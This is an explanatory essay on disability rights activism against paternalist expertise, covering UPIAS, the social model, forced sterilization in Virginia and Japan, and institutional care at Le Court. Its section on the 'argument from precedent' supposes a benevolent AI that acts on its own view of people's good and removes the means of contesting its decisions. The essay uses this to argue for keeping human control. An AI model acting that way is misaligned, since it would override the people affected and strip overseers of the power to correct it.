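# Disability rights activism against paternalist expertise, and what it implies for a benevolent AI

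## What disabled activists objected to, and the argument drawn from it

Disability rights activism is disabled people's political effort to win equal legal standing and control over their own lives. It developed in the decades after the Second World War, in Britain, the United States, Sweden, Japan and elsewhere. For more than a century, doctors, officials, researchers and charities had decided where disabled people should live, what treatment they should get and whether they should have children, often sincerely believing that this was best for them. Disabled people came to contest those decisions under the slogan "nothing about us without us". The argument drawn from this history is that if learned and well-meaning experts got the good of disabled people wrong, people may have reason to keep the power to overrule an AI, even a learned and well-meaning one.

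### The slogan

The phrase is older than the movement. It comes from Central European politics, where its Latin form was *nihil de nobis sine nobis*, and is usually traced to Poland's *Nihil novi* act of 1505, which moved governing authority from the king to the parliament. Owens (2015), in *Exploring the critiques of the social model of disability*, points to a later use in Polish foreign policy of the 1930s, where it meant that no representative should settle a policy without the full and direct participation of the people it affected. She notes that even then it was unclear what "full and direct participation" required.

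How the slogan reached disabled people is only partly known. In *Nothing About Us Without Us*, Charlton (1998) recalls hearing it in South Africa in 1993 from Michael Masutha and, separately, William Rowland, two leaders of Disabled People South Africa. Both had heard it from someone from Eastern Europe, whom Charlton does not name, at an international disability rights conference. Two years later, Charlton saw a newspaper photograph of landless peasants in Mexico marching behind a banner that read "Never Again Without Us", and he took the South African version as the working title of his book.

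James Charlton was a disabled activist and executive vice president of Access Living, a disability organisation in Chicago. His book is based on interviews with more than fifty activists in ten countries over about a decade. He called it as much a polemic as anything else, and acknowledged that it hardly covers people with mental and cognitive disabilities and says too little about deaf people. Above all, it reports that politically active disabled people had begun to proclaim that they "know what is best for themselves and their community".

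In one of those interviews, Joshua Malinga, a Zimbabwean who had polio as a child and grew up partly in a charity's institution, told Charlton about a conference in Winnipeg of Rehabilitation International, a body of rehabilitation professionals. By his count, 200 of the 5,000 delegates were disabled. The disabled delegates demanded half the seats on the executive committee, lost the vote heavily, and broke away to found Disabled Peoples' International, which later took "nothing about us without us" as its slogan. The dispute was over seats, and the disabled delegates did not need to doubt the professionals' expertise to demand them.

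The dispute was also over how many seats disabled people would have, and the slogan is ambiguous on this point. On a modest reading, it demands participation, meaning that authorities should ask disabled people before deciding. An authority can satisfy that demand by consulting people and then doing what it had already planned. Charlton read the slogan as a demand for self-determination, and he called the demand for control the essential theme of all the movement's work.

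### Three things experts claimed to have

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives three conditions for paternalism: one party interferes with another's liberty or autonomy, does so without the other's consent, and does so only because it believes this will improve the other's welfare or otherwise promote their good. Force is not necessary. A doctor who keeps a diagnosis from a patient to spare her distress meets all three, even if the patient never finds out. Suber (1999), in *Paternalism*, attributes the controversy over paternalism to its combination of a benevolent end with coercive means.

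The "only because" in the third condition makes disability history harder to use as evidence. An institution might shelter its residents, relieve their families and save the county money, and its founders might have cared about all three. Only decisions that experts made largely for the disabled person's own sake can show how benevolent authority goes wrong. It is less surprising that decisions made from mixed motives go wrong.

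Experts who decided for disabled people relied on three different claims: that they knew the facts of an impairment, that they knew what life with it was like, and that they had the right to decide. An impairment here means a feature of body or mind, such as paralysis or deafness, described apart from its social effects. A surgeon may correctly tell a man with a broken spine that he will not walk again, but this does not mean the surgeon can tell him how happy he will be in five years. Even if the surgeon could, that would not give the surgeon the authority to choose where the man lives.

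Activists objected to experts' claims to know what disabled people's lives are like, and to make decisions for them, far more than to experts' claims to know the facts. The clearest early text is the *Constitution of the Union of the Physically Impaired Against Segregation* (UPIAS, 1974), the founding document of a small British group whose members included Paul Hunt, a former resident of the Le Court home in Hampshire. Its policy statement accepts that disabled people sometimes need operations, drugs, nursing care and therapists, but "rejects entirely" any right of medical or other experts to tell them how to live, withhold information from them or take decisions behind their backs. The members wrote that they already knew how it felt to be poor, isolated, stared at and "done good to", far better than any able-bodied expert did.

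UPIAS opposed authorities who decided when residents of institutions got up and went to bed, restricted their visitors, or moved them to another institution against their will. Medical facts about muscular dystrophy don't settle when an adult who has it should go to bed.

In the same document, UPIAS granted that segregated homes and schools had been progress in their day, when many physically impaired people could not have survived without them. Its complaint was that technology and society had since changed and the institutions had not. Part of the charge against the experts is therefore that they were out of date, rather than that they had been wrong all along.

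Activists also did not divide people into professionals who know facts and disabled people who know feelings. Vic Finkelstein, a founding member of UPIAS and one of the sharpest critics of expert control, was a clinical psychologist. *Recognising the expertise of people with disability* (Evidence & Policy Blog, 2025) describes the division as a continuing harm because it reduces disabled people to informants whose stories non-disabled professionals interpret, and leaves no place for disabled people with professional qualifications.

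### An argument with friends

UPIAS's best-documented quarrel was with allies. On 22 November 1975 it met the Disability Alliance, a new federation of organisations campaigning for a state income for disabled people. The sociologist Peter Townsend, who spoke for the Alliance, had written to UPIAS that he supported all its objectives and would like to become an associate member. UPIAS and the Disability Alliance's *Fundamental Principles of Disability* (1976) includes a summary of the meeting's tape recording that both sides approved.

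Before the meeting, Townsend had agreed to UPIAS's principles, including that disabled people should take control of their own lives "with the advice and help of others", and that experts must be committed to promoting such control. The UPIAS speakers asked why, in that case, some thirty experts had worked out the Alliance's income proposals before its constitution had secured any role for disabled people. Townsend answered that the experts were there "to give dignity to an exchange of correspondence with the Prime Minister". He also cited a lack of time and money. The UPIAS speakers replied that they were poor too, but had still circulated the letters to every member.

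UPIAS had much the stronger argument about who had been involved, but it is less clear which side had the stronger argument about policy. Finkelstein objected that the Alliance's scheme would send panels of professionals round with tape measures to assess disabled people, and so tighten the professions' hold over them. Townsend asked how anyone could pay disabled people an income without assessing how disabled they were. He was told that disablement "is not a question of degree", which does not help an official who has to allocate a budget, and Hunt offered to discuss incomes at another meeting. When Townsend said that social scientists find it hard to separate cause from effect in such matters, Finkelstein called the answer unacceptable. Yet evidence is needed to establish whether exclusion from work causes disabled people's poverty, and how much of it. People with an impairment know a great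 deal about living with it, but that experience gives them less authority on the causes of poverty across a whole country. In its written commentary, UPIAS claimed that authority as well, urging disabled people "to become their own experts".

### The medical and social models

The two sides disagreed about what disability is. The medical model is the view that a disabled person's disadvantages come from the impairment and are for professionals to treat. Mostly critics use that name, but the view also appeared in official sources. Barnes, in *Understanding the Social Model of Disability*, cites the World Health Organization's 1980 classification, which a team of social scientists drew up without involving disabled people. In that scheme, an impairment is a loss or abnormality of structure or function. It leads to a disability, which is a restriction in performing activities in the normal way,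 and either of these can lead to a handicap, which is a disadvantage in filling a normal social role. The scheme allowed social and cultural factors some part in the last step, but the sequence still began in the body.

UPIAS had already separated impairment from disability. The 1976 booklet defines impairment as lacking all or part of a limb, or having a defective limb, organ or bodily mechanism. It defines disability as "the disadvantage or restriction of activity caused by a contemporary social organisation" that takes little or no account of people with physical impairments, and so excludes them from mainstream social life. The group's best-known statement is that "it is society which disables physically impaired people." Mike Oliver, a disabled activist and lecturer, named this way of thinking the "social model" in 1981. Later organisations dropped the restriction to physical impairments.

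A woman who uses a wheelchair wants to enter a library with six steps at the door. According to the medical model, she cannot get in because her legs are paralysed, and the remedy, if there is one, lies with surgeons and therapists. According to the social model, she cannot get in because somebody built steps and no ramp. Both explanations are true in the sense that changing either her legs or the entrance would let her in. The models differ on which of the two to treat as the problem, and therefore on who has to do something about it. At a library with a ramp, she would have the same impairment but, as far as entering goes, no disability. UPIAS made a similar point about glasses, arguing that people with mildly poor sight are probably no worse off financially than their neighbours because society is set up for people who wear glasses.

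The choice of model also affects who counts as an expert. A spine specialist is the right person to ask if the problem is a woman's spine, but if the problem is a doorway she can't get through, she knows at least as much about it as any doctor.

Suppose she also has severe nerve pain, or fatigue that keeps her in bed three days a week. The ramp helps with neither. This is the main objection to the social model, and disabled people themselves pressed it. Owens cites the disabled writer Liz Crow's point that pain or chronic illness can restrict someone so much that external barriers become irrelevant. Critics have similarly argued that it may be impossible to adjust the surroundings enough to remove the disadvantage of a learning disability.

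Barnes replies that the distinction between impairment and disability is pragmatic. It directs attention to what people can change by political means, without denying that some impairments limit what a person can do or that disabled people sometimes need medicine. Oliver, in *The Disability Movement and the Professions*, similarly says that illness and disability are different, and that *most* of disabled people's difficulties call for changes to the environment. Barnes adds that several of the critics later acknowledged the model's value, including Jenny Morris, who wrote that it "gives us the words to describe our inequality".

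The reply succeeds in defending the social model as a guide to action, but it requires dropping the suggestion that society causes everything bad about an impaired life. How much of the disadvantage is social then becomes an open question, and the answer differs for paraplegia, deafness and chronic pain. Owens reports that in the version of the model common in Nordic countries, impairment and surroundings interact along a continuum, which accommodates pain more easily. The British version is more politically forceful. Here, the social model means the view that the way society is arranged imposes *much or all* of the disadvantage. The difference between "much" and "all" matters a good deal when experts predict how a disabled person's life will go.

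### The argument from precedent

Many fears about advanced AI concern systems with bad aims, or bad people in charge of them. The argument from precedent grants the opposite. It concerns a benevolent AI, a hypothetical system that sincerely aims at people's good and has enough power to act on its own view of what that is. Contestation here means challenging a decision in a way that those who made it must answer, through courts, votes, protest or refusal. The argument runs:

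1. Well-meaning experts with authority over disabled people repeatedly misjudged their good.
2. The errors came to light largely because disabled people contested them.
3. Contestation worked because disabled people had some power.
4. A benevolent AI would share the causes of the experts' errors, and could remove the means of contesting them.

Therefore people should keep control even over a benevolent AI.

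The conclusion uses the strong reading of the slogan. An AI that listened patiently to everyone and then did what it thought best would meet the demand for participation, but the argument would still count against it.

Each premise could be false independently of the others. The first needs support from later evidence about how people's lives went, because activists can also be wrong and their objections alone do not prove that an expert was mistaken. The second is open to question because errors also come to light through new research, journalism, or a change in what is technically possible. UPIAS itself credited the gains of the preceding decades to the struggles of disabled people and their families "together with advances in technology and medical science". The third is uncertain because UPIAS described disabled people as "a small, weak, minority group" that needed able-bodied help. If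 that is right, some of the power that made contestation work belonged to their allies, and it matters whether disabled people forced a change or persuaded others to make it.

The cases that follow, from forced sterilization to facilitated communication, test these three premises. In some of them, the activists were partly or wholly mistaken. The fourth premise is about machines, so no case from the history of disability can settle it. A later section discusses it, along with whether a benevolent AI would repeat the experts' mistakes.

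## Forced sterilization for the patient's own good

In the early twentieth century, American states began to pass laws that let officials sterilize people without their consent. The laws came out of eugenics, a movement to improve a population's inherited qualities by controlling who has children. Eugenicists mostly argued that sterilization was good for society, but the officials who ran the programmes also said it was good for the patient, and in Virginia they said so in court.

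### The case of Carrie Buck

Encyclopedia Virginia's *Buck v. Bell (1927)* gives the fullest account of the case. Carrie Buck grew up in Charlottesville with foster parents, John and Alice Dobbs. In 1923 she became pregnant; by her account, the Dobbses' nephew had raped her. The Dobbses took the pregnancy as a sign that she was promiscuous and therefore "feebleminded", a loose diagnosis of the time for low intelligence. At their request, a court committed her in January 1924. She gave birth to a daughter, Vivian, in March, and in June entered the Virginia State Colony for Epileptics and Feeble-Minded, near Lynchburg. Her mother, Emma, was already there, committed four years earlier as a "low grade moron" who had a child out of wedlock.

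That same March, Virginia had passed a law allowing state institutions to sterilize inmates. The colony's superintendent, Albert Priddy, strongly supported sterilization but wanted the courts to approve the law before he relied on it. His board approved sixteen candidates in September. Priddy shelved every order except Buck's, then had her state-appointed guardian appeal it. According to Antonios and Raup's *Buck v. Bell (1927)*, he was confident that he could use three generations of her family to show that her condition was hereditary.

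Priddy hired Aubrey Strode, who had drafted the law, to defend the colony. Buck's lawyer was Irving Whitehead, a former member of the colony's board, a supporter of sterilization and a childhood friend of Strode's.

The trial took five hours on 18 November 1924. Strode called a nurse, three teachers and several other local witnesses. Only two of them had ever met Buck, and only one had dealt with her recently. Strode then turned to experts. Joseph DeJarnette, who ran an asylum in Staunton, testified that feeblemindedness runs in families. Whitehead asked if he had ever traced a family line back to where the trouble began. DeJarnette said no, and joked that Adam was "a little off himself on some things". Arthur Estabrook, a eugenics researcher, had spent a single day interviewing and photographing Carrie, Emma and Vivian, and concluded that they probably came from "a defective strain". Harry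 Laughlin, whose model sterilization law Strode had drawn on, presented a brief that put Carrie's mental age at nine and Emma's at just under eight.

Priddy's argument also depended on Vivian being abnormal, and she was not yet eight months old. According to Antonios and Raup, he had the trial delayed while he looked for evidence. A Red Cross social worker, Caroline Wilhelm, had said several times that she could find nothing wrong with the baby. Two weeks before the trial she visited again, compared Vivian with the Dobbses' grandchild, who was three days older, and decided there was some difference. She could not say what it was, but testified that Vivian was "not quite a normal baby".

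Whitehead called no witnesses. He did not challenge weak testimony, conceded disputed facts, and at times seemed to argue for sterilization himself. The legal historian Paul Lombardo, who wrote a history of the case, remarked that a bystander might have thought both lawyers were working for Priddy.

The judge ruled for the colony in February 1925. Priddy had died a month earlier, so his successor, John Bell, took his place in the suit. Virginia's highest court upheld the order, and on 2 May 1927 the US Supreme Court did the same by 8 votes to 1. Justice Pierce Butler dissented without giving reasons.

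### What the state promised her

People mostly remember the Supreme Court's opinion in *Buck v. Bell* (Holmes, 1927) for the sentence "Three generations of imbeciles are enough", but it also sets out the benevolent argument for sterilization. Under the statute, as Holmes summarised it, a superintendent could have an inmate sterilized when he thought it "for the best interests of the patients and of society". The legislature reasoned that Virginia was confining many people who would be a menace if released, but who could safely leave and support themselves if sterilized. The trial court had found that the operation would promote Buck's welfare. Priddy had testified that after surgery she could work and even marry, and Strode argued in his brief that the procedure would be painless and improve her life.

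Bell sterilized Carrie Buck on 19 October 1927, and the colony released her within a month. If her only alternative was to stay in the colony for as long as she could bear children, the operation may have left her better off. But the state had created that choice by confining her, and it counted ending that harm as a benefit.

Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., who wrote the opinion, called sterilization a sacrifice "often not felt to be such by those concerned". He cited nothing to support this, and the opinion contains no sign that anyone had asked Buck how she felt.

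Still, the Court decided the case on society's interests rather than the patient's. Holmes compared sterilization to compulsory vaccination, wrote of society "being swamped with incompetence", and noted that releasing sterilized inmates would make room in the asylum for others. Virginia's officials also had mixed motives, so the case is better evidence of what confident experts can get wrong than of what purely benevolent ones would do.

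The diagnosis was wrong. Lombardo found school report cards for both Carrie and Vivian with adequate marks, and Vivian made the honour roll in 1931, a year before she died at age eight. Carrie married twice. When Lombardo interviewed her in 1983, shortly before her death, she again said she had been raped. Even the stories about Emma were doubtful. Antonios and Raup note that she was married to Carrie's father, and that the hospital listed her as married each time she was admitted to give birth.

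UPIAS did not dispute doctors' medical knowledge, so it might have conceded too much to Virginia's experts, who were wrong about the facts as well as about who should decide. But Buck's having no intellectual disability doesn't settle whether the state could rightly have sterilized her if she had had one. Someone could object to her misdiagnosis and still support the sterilization law.

### The suit that taught officials to write a better law

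At least one of Priddy's patients had ended up in court before Buck. An earlier Virginia law, passed in 1916, did not mention sterilization but authorised medical procedures that "tend to the mental and physical betterment of said patients". Under that law, Priddy treated women for what he called "chronic pelvic disorder", which he said required cutting their fallopian tubes. Most of the women were of childbearing age and about to be paroled, and he sometimes made the operation a condition of release. By the end of 1916 the colony had sterilized twenty women. Some were married, and some did not immediately learn that they could no longer have children.

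In 1917 George Mallory of Richmond sued the colony for $5,000. He said it had detained his wife, Willie, and their daughter Nannie without due process, and sterilized Willie against her will. The jury accepted Priddy's defence that he had operated only out of medical necessity. In 1918 Virginia's highest court upheld the verdict, but freed the family members who were still detained.

The Mallorys won their freedom but lost their case over sterilization. The suit had a larger effect on the officials. In 1920 Strode drafted two bills that became law. One made the state pay superintendents' legal costs in such cases, and the other retroactively legalised the commitment of everyone then held in a state mental institution. His 1924 law openly authorised sterilization and required, as safeguards, notice to the inmate, a guardian, a hearing before the board, a written record, and two levels of appeal.

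Three years later, those safeguards helped to defeat Buck. Holmes listed them at length and concluded that "the rights of the patient are most carefully considered". The law did contain all of them, but they didn't give Buck a lawyer who wanted to win.

This case is a problem for the argument from precedent, which relies on people challenging decisions to correct mistakes. A family with few resources and little public sympathy challenged a decision, and the authority used what it learned to make the next decision harder to challenge.

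### What ended the operations

States sterilized 8,515 Americans between 1907 and 1927, and almost 28,000 in the ten years after the ruling, more than six times the earlier yearly rate. Seven states and Puerto Rico passed their first sterilization laws, and other states rewrote theirs to match Virginia's. Virginia sterilized about 8,300 people between 1927 and 1972. Antonios and Raup put the national total above 60,000.

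The Catholic Church opposed the programme early. On 31 December 1930, Pope Pius XI issued an encyclical against those who "put eugenics before aims of a higher order". Most of the programme's busiest decade was still to come, so the Church's opposition cannot have stopped the existing laws, though it may have kept others from passing.

From the beginning, many scientists and sociologists recognised that the evidence linking heredity and crime was thin, but states legislated anyway. In 1929 the philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that existing knowledge was inadequate for wider sterilization, though he did not rule it out in future. He thought that some American states had presented moral disapproval as science, which fairly describes what happened to Buck. In England, where eugenics began, sterilization laws never took hold. People therefore knew enough at the time to avoid the American mistake,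 but the court heard from only one side.

The discovery of Nazi crimes probably did a great deal to discredit eugenics, but the effect was slow. At Nuremberg, prosecutors attacked the sterilizations in the concentration camps, and several defendants cited *Buck v. Bell* in their defence. Virginia went on sterilizing people for another quarter of a century. The US Supreme Court had outlawed sterilization as a punishment in *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942), but that didn't stop Virginia, whose law already disclaimed any intention to punish. The Court has never overruled *Buck v. Bell*.

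Virginia repealed its sterilization law in 1974. In December 1980, the American Civil Liberties Union sued on behalf of people who had been sterilized at the Lynchburg colony. A federal court held that the operations had been legal, though it found cause to believe that officials had not always followed the correct procedure. The state then settled and agreed to try to find the survivors, tell them what the operation had done, and offer counselling and medical treatment.

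That last promise helps to explain why so few victims had protested. Some did not know they had been sterilized, so they could not contest the decision. The colony sterilized Carrie's sister Doris in 1928 and told her the operation was for appendicitis. She did not learn the truth for years.

The dates best fit a slow loss of respectability. The Church, sceptical scientists and Nuremberg all contributed to it, though nobody can now tell how much each did. The sterilized people had almost no part in it. Their testimony mattered later, when Lombardo and others established how wrong the original case had been. This partly supports the claim that errors come to light because disabled people contest them, but in Virginia that happened after the last sterilization.

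### Japan

Japan's programme outlasted Virginia's by more than twenty years. Parliament unanimously passed the Eugenic Protection Law in 1948, at a time of worry about overpopulation and illegal abortions, according to *旧優生保護法に係るこれまでの経緯*, a chronology by the health ministry (厚生労働省). The law's stated aims were to prevent the birth of "inferior descendants" and to protect the lives and health of mothers.

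The Supreme Court of Japan's *2023 (Ju) 1319* (2024) describes how the law worked. A doctor could sterilize a patient with the consent of the patient and any spouse if either of them or a close relative had one of various hereditary conditions. Leprosy also qualified. A doctor could also apply to a prefectural board to sterilize a patient without consent, and the board could approve the operation as necessary in the public interest. In 1952 parliament let the boards also approve sterilizing people whose mental illness or intellectual disability was *not* hereditary, if the person legally responsible for them agreed.

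In 1953 the health ministry told prefectural governors that physical restraint, anaesthetics or deception might be permissible where truly unavoidable. In 1954 and 1957, its officials complained that prefectures were performing fewer sterilizations than they had planned or budgeted for. About 25,000 people had been sterilized by the time parliament removed the provisions in 1996.

The plaintiffs in the 2024 case included a deaf couple who married in 1960. When the wife became pregnant that year, her mother took her to a hospital, where doctors performed an abortion and sterilized her. They treated the mother's consent as the couple's. Another plaintiff, a woman with cerebral palsy who was born in 1955, was 12 or 13 when a doctor sterilized her with a board's approval.

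Disabled people had more influence on the end of the Japanese law than on the end of the American ones. The health ministry's chronology places the 1996 repeal amid growing efforts to secure disabled people's rights. Compensation took much longer. The UN Human Rights Committee called for it in 1998 and the Japanese bar association in 2001, and both later repeated the call. In 2006 the government replied that it was not considering payments for operations that had been legal. The couple and other victims sued in September 2018. Seven months later parliament passed a law granting each victim 3.2 million yen, without accepting legal liability. Two decades of recommendations had not led to compensation, so the lawsuits probably deserve most of the credit.

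On 3 July 2024 Japan's Supreme Court held unanimously that the sterilization provisions had violated the constitution. The state had argued that a 20-year limit barred the claims. The judges called this argument an abuse of rights, because the state had insisted for years that the operations were lawful and many victims had been in no position to sue.

The judges also considered patients who had signed a consent form. The law could not ensure that these patients consented freely, and others could easily have pressured them. More fundamentally, the judges held that the state offends a person's dignity merely by asking them to give up having children because it considers such people inferior. They therefore treated the operations done with consent as forced. On this reasoning, an authority can do wrong by offering a choice as well as by overriding one, which goes further than the usual objection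 to paternalism.

Prime Minister Fumio Kishida apologised the same day and promised to meet the victims (Cabinet Public Affairs Office, *Press Conference by Prime Minister Kishida Regarding the Ruling on a Lawsuit*, 2024). In October parliament passed a new compensation law. Its preamble describes the victims as having lost the chance to decide for themselves whether to have and raise children (こども家庭庁 [Children and Families Agency], *「旧優生保護法に基づく優生手術等を受けた者等に対する補償金等の支給等に関する法律」の公布について*, 2024). The law pays 15 million yen to each sterilized person and 5 million to a spouse, and relatives can claim if the person has died.

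Few people have claimed compensation. By the end of September 2026, people had made 2,847 claims of all kinds and the government had approved 2,061, according to *旧優生保護法の補償審査、第20回部会で49件中23件を認定* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report based on the agency's figures. Only 933 of the approvals were compensation for sterilized people themselves. Sterilized people and the families of those who had died had made 1,692 claims for compensation, equal to about 7 percent of the 25,000 operations. Only 42 claims of any kind arrived that September.

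Missing records and old age make it harder to claim compensation. When records are missing, the review panel accepts testimony that is plausible and not clearly unreasonable. Seven of the eight sterilized people whose compensation it approved in October 2026 were in their seventies or older. Other sterilized people may not know that the scheme exists, or what was done to them. Hyogo Prefecture planned to send leaflets to all 450,000 households in twelve municipalities from November, according to *強制不妊救済へ発信強化* (那谷, 2026). Claims close in January 2030.

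### The laws in force today

In the United States, new laws replaced the eugenic ones. The National Women's Law Center's 2022 report *Forced Sterilization of Disabled People in the United States* counted 31 states, plus Washington, D.C., where a court could authorize sterilizing a disabled person without their consent. Two states banned the practice in most cases, and the law in the other 17 was unclear. Most of the current laws date from the 1970s and 1980s, but Iowa and Nevada passed theirs in 2019. Seventeen of the 31 states expressly allowed sterilizing children.

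In a typical case, a parent or guardian petitions a judge. The judge first decides whether the person, usually a woman, understands sterilization well enough to consent or refuse. If she does, her answer is final. Otherwise, the judge decides whether the operation is in her best interests, considering, for example, whether she is likely to become pregnant, whether pregnancy or motherhood would be hard for her, and whether other contraception would work.

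Virginia's 1924 statute already used the phrase "best interests", but applied it to society's interests as well. Defenders of the newer laws consider this difference crucial, because the old laws tried to prevent the birth of disabled children, while the new ones are meant to help the woman herself. She might find pregnancy frightening, or be unable to raise a child. Some parents seek a hysterectomy because menstruation distresses a daughter who does not understand why she is bleeding. Others fear sexual abuse. Defenders argue that a hearing before a judge protects her better than leaving the decision to her family and a doctor.

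The National Women's Law Center grants that supporters of forced sterilization may want to help, but argues that sterilization does not reduce sexual violence and that reversible contraception exists. It adds that many disabled people want children and can raise them with support, but judges sometimes treat the lack of that support, or of sex education, as a reason to sterilize. In most states, judges don't have to ensure that anyone has explained the operation to the woman in a way she can understand, so a finding that she cannot consent may reflect a poor explanation.

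Pennsylvania law required proof that no other contraception was possible, but judges approved the sterilization of a woman known as CW, who had never tried the pill, because they thought she might react badly to it or stop taking it. A judge ordered the sterilization of Tempie Johnson, a 20-year-old who said she wanted children, after hearing that she stayed out late, had boyfriends and disliked cooking. This evidence is uncomfortably similar to the evidence against Carrie Buck. Kirsten Johnson of Illinois, whose guardian thought motherhood would be too hard for her, fought the petition with the help of advocates and won in 2008.

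These laws come closer to pure paternalism than Virginia's did, so they should be a better test of what benevolent authority does. But the evidence is poor, because judges usually hear the petitions in private and no one has to count them. The known cases show that some judges reasoned badly, but not how often, or how the women's lives went afterwards.

Colorado has since repealed its law through the Colorado General Assembly's *HB26-1040* (2026), which removed the special court process for sterilizing people with intellectual and developmental disabilities. According to PolicyRisk's *Colorado HB26-1040* (2026), people who cannot make the decision can still be sterilized against their will, but only if there is an imminent threat to life or health. The repeal was due to take effect on 12 August 2026 unless a petition forced a referendum. National Disability Radio reported that disabled self-advocates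 campaigned for the repeal alongside a legal advocacy organisation, and here they helped to change the law while it could still be used. If no other state has changed its law since 2022, thirty still allow forced sterilization.

Repealing a sterilization law without replacing it can leave disabled people unprotected. The National Women's Law Center warns that in states without such a law, some guardians may be arranging operations without asking a judge. Strict bans in Alaska and North Carolina, however, also block some disabled people who want to be sterilized. The Center argues that disabled people should make the decision themselves, with support. That is convincing for Tempie Johnson, who could say what she wanted. It gives much less guidance about a woman who cannot form any view about having children, even with the best help, and whose parents want a hysterectomy to spare her pain or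 distress. Somebody else has to decide for her, even if the decision is not to operate.

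## Residential institutions and the independent living movement

The residents of Le Court, a home for physically disabled adults in Hampshire, could say clearly what they wanted, and they quarrelled with the people who ran it over bedtimes, alcohol, love affairs and seats on the management committee. Paul Hunt, who later founded UPIAS, learned his politics there. He had muscular dystrophy and spent his teenage years on hospital wards for the "chronic" sick, among much older men and people who were dying. According to the People's History Museum's *Free our people* (2023), he lobbied to get out and moved to Le Court in 1956, at 19.

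Le Court's residents were unusually free. Luke Beesley, who edited the *Collected Works of Paul Hunt* (2022), thinks this was largely because nobody had planned the home properly. Leonard Cheshire, a celebrated wartime bomber pilot, began by nursing one dying man in a mansion he had bought from an aunt. He filled the other bedrooms with people hospitals wanted to discharge, then left to open more homes without giving any instructions. The residents elected a Welfare Committee, which settled the daily running of the home with the warden, including admissions and how the staff did their jobs. They got up when they liked, spent afternoons in the pub, and edited a magazine, the *Cheshire Smile*, which became the charity's main link with its supporters.

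The charity then put a management committee, often including retired officers, over each home. From 1960 the managers at Le Court tried to restore order. They laid off workers who sided with the residents and threatened to expel residents who objected too strongly to new rules. When residents argued in the magazine for sharing power, Cheshire accused them of selfishness and of not knowing what their contented neighbours wanted. Some of the neighbours may well have been content, but many people in the charity's other homes were grateful for any escape from a hospital ward, or afraid of going back to one, so their silence is hard to interpret.

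The charity also found outspoken residents useful. In *A Fragile Alliance*, Beesley argues that reforming charities of this kind encouraged residents to edit journals and raise funds to help change public attitudes, while severely restricting how they could live.

### *A Life Apart*

In 1962 Hunt and several other residents asked for help from Eric Miller and Geraldine Gwynne of the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations, a London research body that studied how groups behave. Hunt (1981) recalled in *Settling Accounts with the Parasite People* that the residents wanted seats on the management and feared losing freedoms they had already won, including choosing their own bedtimes, drinking alcohol, having relationships without interference, and leaving the building without notifying anyone. They had assumed, "naively", that experts on group dynamics would take their side.

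In 1966 the Ministry of Health agreed to pay for a three-year, part-time pilot study. Miller and Gwynne visited about twenty institutions, interviewed people in five of them, and did some "action research" at Le Court. In *A Life Apart* (1972), they wrote that people in institutions were marked by more than their impairments. Society had "written off" these people, who were "in effect socially dead". They saw the institution's task as looking after residents between social and physical death.

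Miller and Gwynne thought that institutions went about this in two ways. "Warehousing" meant treating residents as passive hospital patients and concentrating on keeping them alive. "Horticulture" meant developing their unused abilities and helping them lead full lives. The Le Court residents wanted horticulture. Miller and Gwynne saw some merit in it, but recommended combining it with warehousing because they thought residents also had needs that came from being dependent. They argued that an institution that set out to be a better place to die in would probably also be a better place to live in.

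They had some reason to think about dying. Gutman's *Younger Adults in Long-Term Care Facilities* (1989) reproduces their figures for the 147 residents of the five institutions. About two-fifths had a condition that usually gets worse, such as multiple sclerosis or muscular dystrophy, and seven in ten needed full help to bathe. Constant encouragement to be independent may burden someone who loses a little more strength every year. Gutman also cites a similar unit at Danesbury Hospital in Hertfordshire, where half of the long-stay patients who arrived between 1957 and 1971 died on the unit, as did about three-quarters of those who arrived over the next fourteen years.

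Miller and Gwynne called life in institutions a "living death" and were appalled by some of what they saw, including a consultant who stripped a patient to display her deformed legs. The passages that Hunt quotes show that they took society's rejection of disabled people as a fact and asked how staff could cope with it. Those passages don't establish Beesley's claim that they thought the rejection wholly justified. Miller and Gwynne's recommendations were mostly for staff: Tavistock-style training, a new profession devoted to the care of "cripples", and retired officers or colonial officials as heads of homes.

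### Hunt's objections

Hunt reviewed the book in the *Cheshire Smile* in 1972, two years after he left Le Court. His best objection was that Miller and Gwynne had never compared life in institutions with the alternatives. They reported meeting no resident who was fully self-supporting, and presumed that people who could afford to live elsewhere did so. If that was true, people were in institutions partly because they were poor, and Miller and Gwynne should have studied those who lived elsewhere. Half of the 147 residents needed no help to use the lavatory, so it is hard to believe that all of them needed an institution.

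Hunt had already proposed an alternative in a letter to the *Guardian* that February. He suggested small groups of flats within ordinary housing schemes, where perhaps half a dozen severely disabled people could each have their own home, share some facilities and get daily help. Similar experiments had begun in Britain and abroad. He acknowledged that they did nothing for people who needed a place the next day, and he left open whether residential homes might have some long-term role. But he argued that nobody could judge an institution without knowing how well its residents could live outside it.

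He also attacked the research itself. All five institutions were within easy reach of London, and the two run by charities were both Cheshire Homes, and not typical ones. The researchers had visited institutions but had not stayed in any. Some of their tables were wrong on points that anyone could check.

Miller and Gwynne also attributed residents' criticism of their surroundings to the residents' distress at their own unalterable condition. On this view, a resident's anger at being put to bed at eight was not evidence that eight was too early.

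Hunt's later article is much angrier. He died in 1979, and his wife Judy prepared his draft for publication with some amendments. Miller and Gwynne had several times called residents parasites, and Hunt applied the word to them, saying they had made careers out of the residents' misery. By then *A Life Apart* was one of four set books for an Open University course on disability, and Miller was a paid consultant to the course. Hunt compared the pair to social scientists who advise on running concentration camps more efficiently but never help the inmates get out. The comparison is unfair to a study of homes like the one Hunt had lobbied to enter, but it conveys how betrayed the residents felt.

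### Was detachment the mistake?

Miller and Gwynne tried hard to be detached. They found themselves swinging between pity for the residents and sympathy for the staff who faced the residents' demands. To steady themselves, they underwent psychoanalysis, relied on a colleague outside the study, and kept other projects going.

Hunt argued that researchers who take no side between an institution and its residents are less objective as a result, because they treat the institution as given and ask only how to run it better. The residents need to know whether it has to exist at all. They also have the strongest motive to get the answer right, because a campaign that leaves out an important fact will fail.

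He was right about the question Miller and Gwynne had chosen. Their terms of reference were to find out what was involved "in providing residential care for incurables", which assumed that such people needed residential care. Miller and Gwynne mentioned new technology and help at home only to dismiss them as irrelevant, and they left out Sweden's Fokus scheme, which already gave severely impaired people flats and personal help.

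It is less clear that detachment was to blame. A researcher with no loyalties could have compared Le Court with Fokus. Hunt himself had used an outsider's survey to support his own case. In a 1970 article arguing for single rooms in a new home, he cited Peter Townsend's research on old people's homes, in which 72 percent of the residents interviewed preferred a room of their own. Hunt admitted in the same article that "nothing definite is known" about what disabled residents wanted. To find out, someone would have had to ask all of them, including those who disagreed with him.

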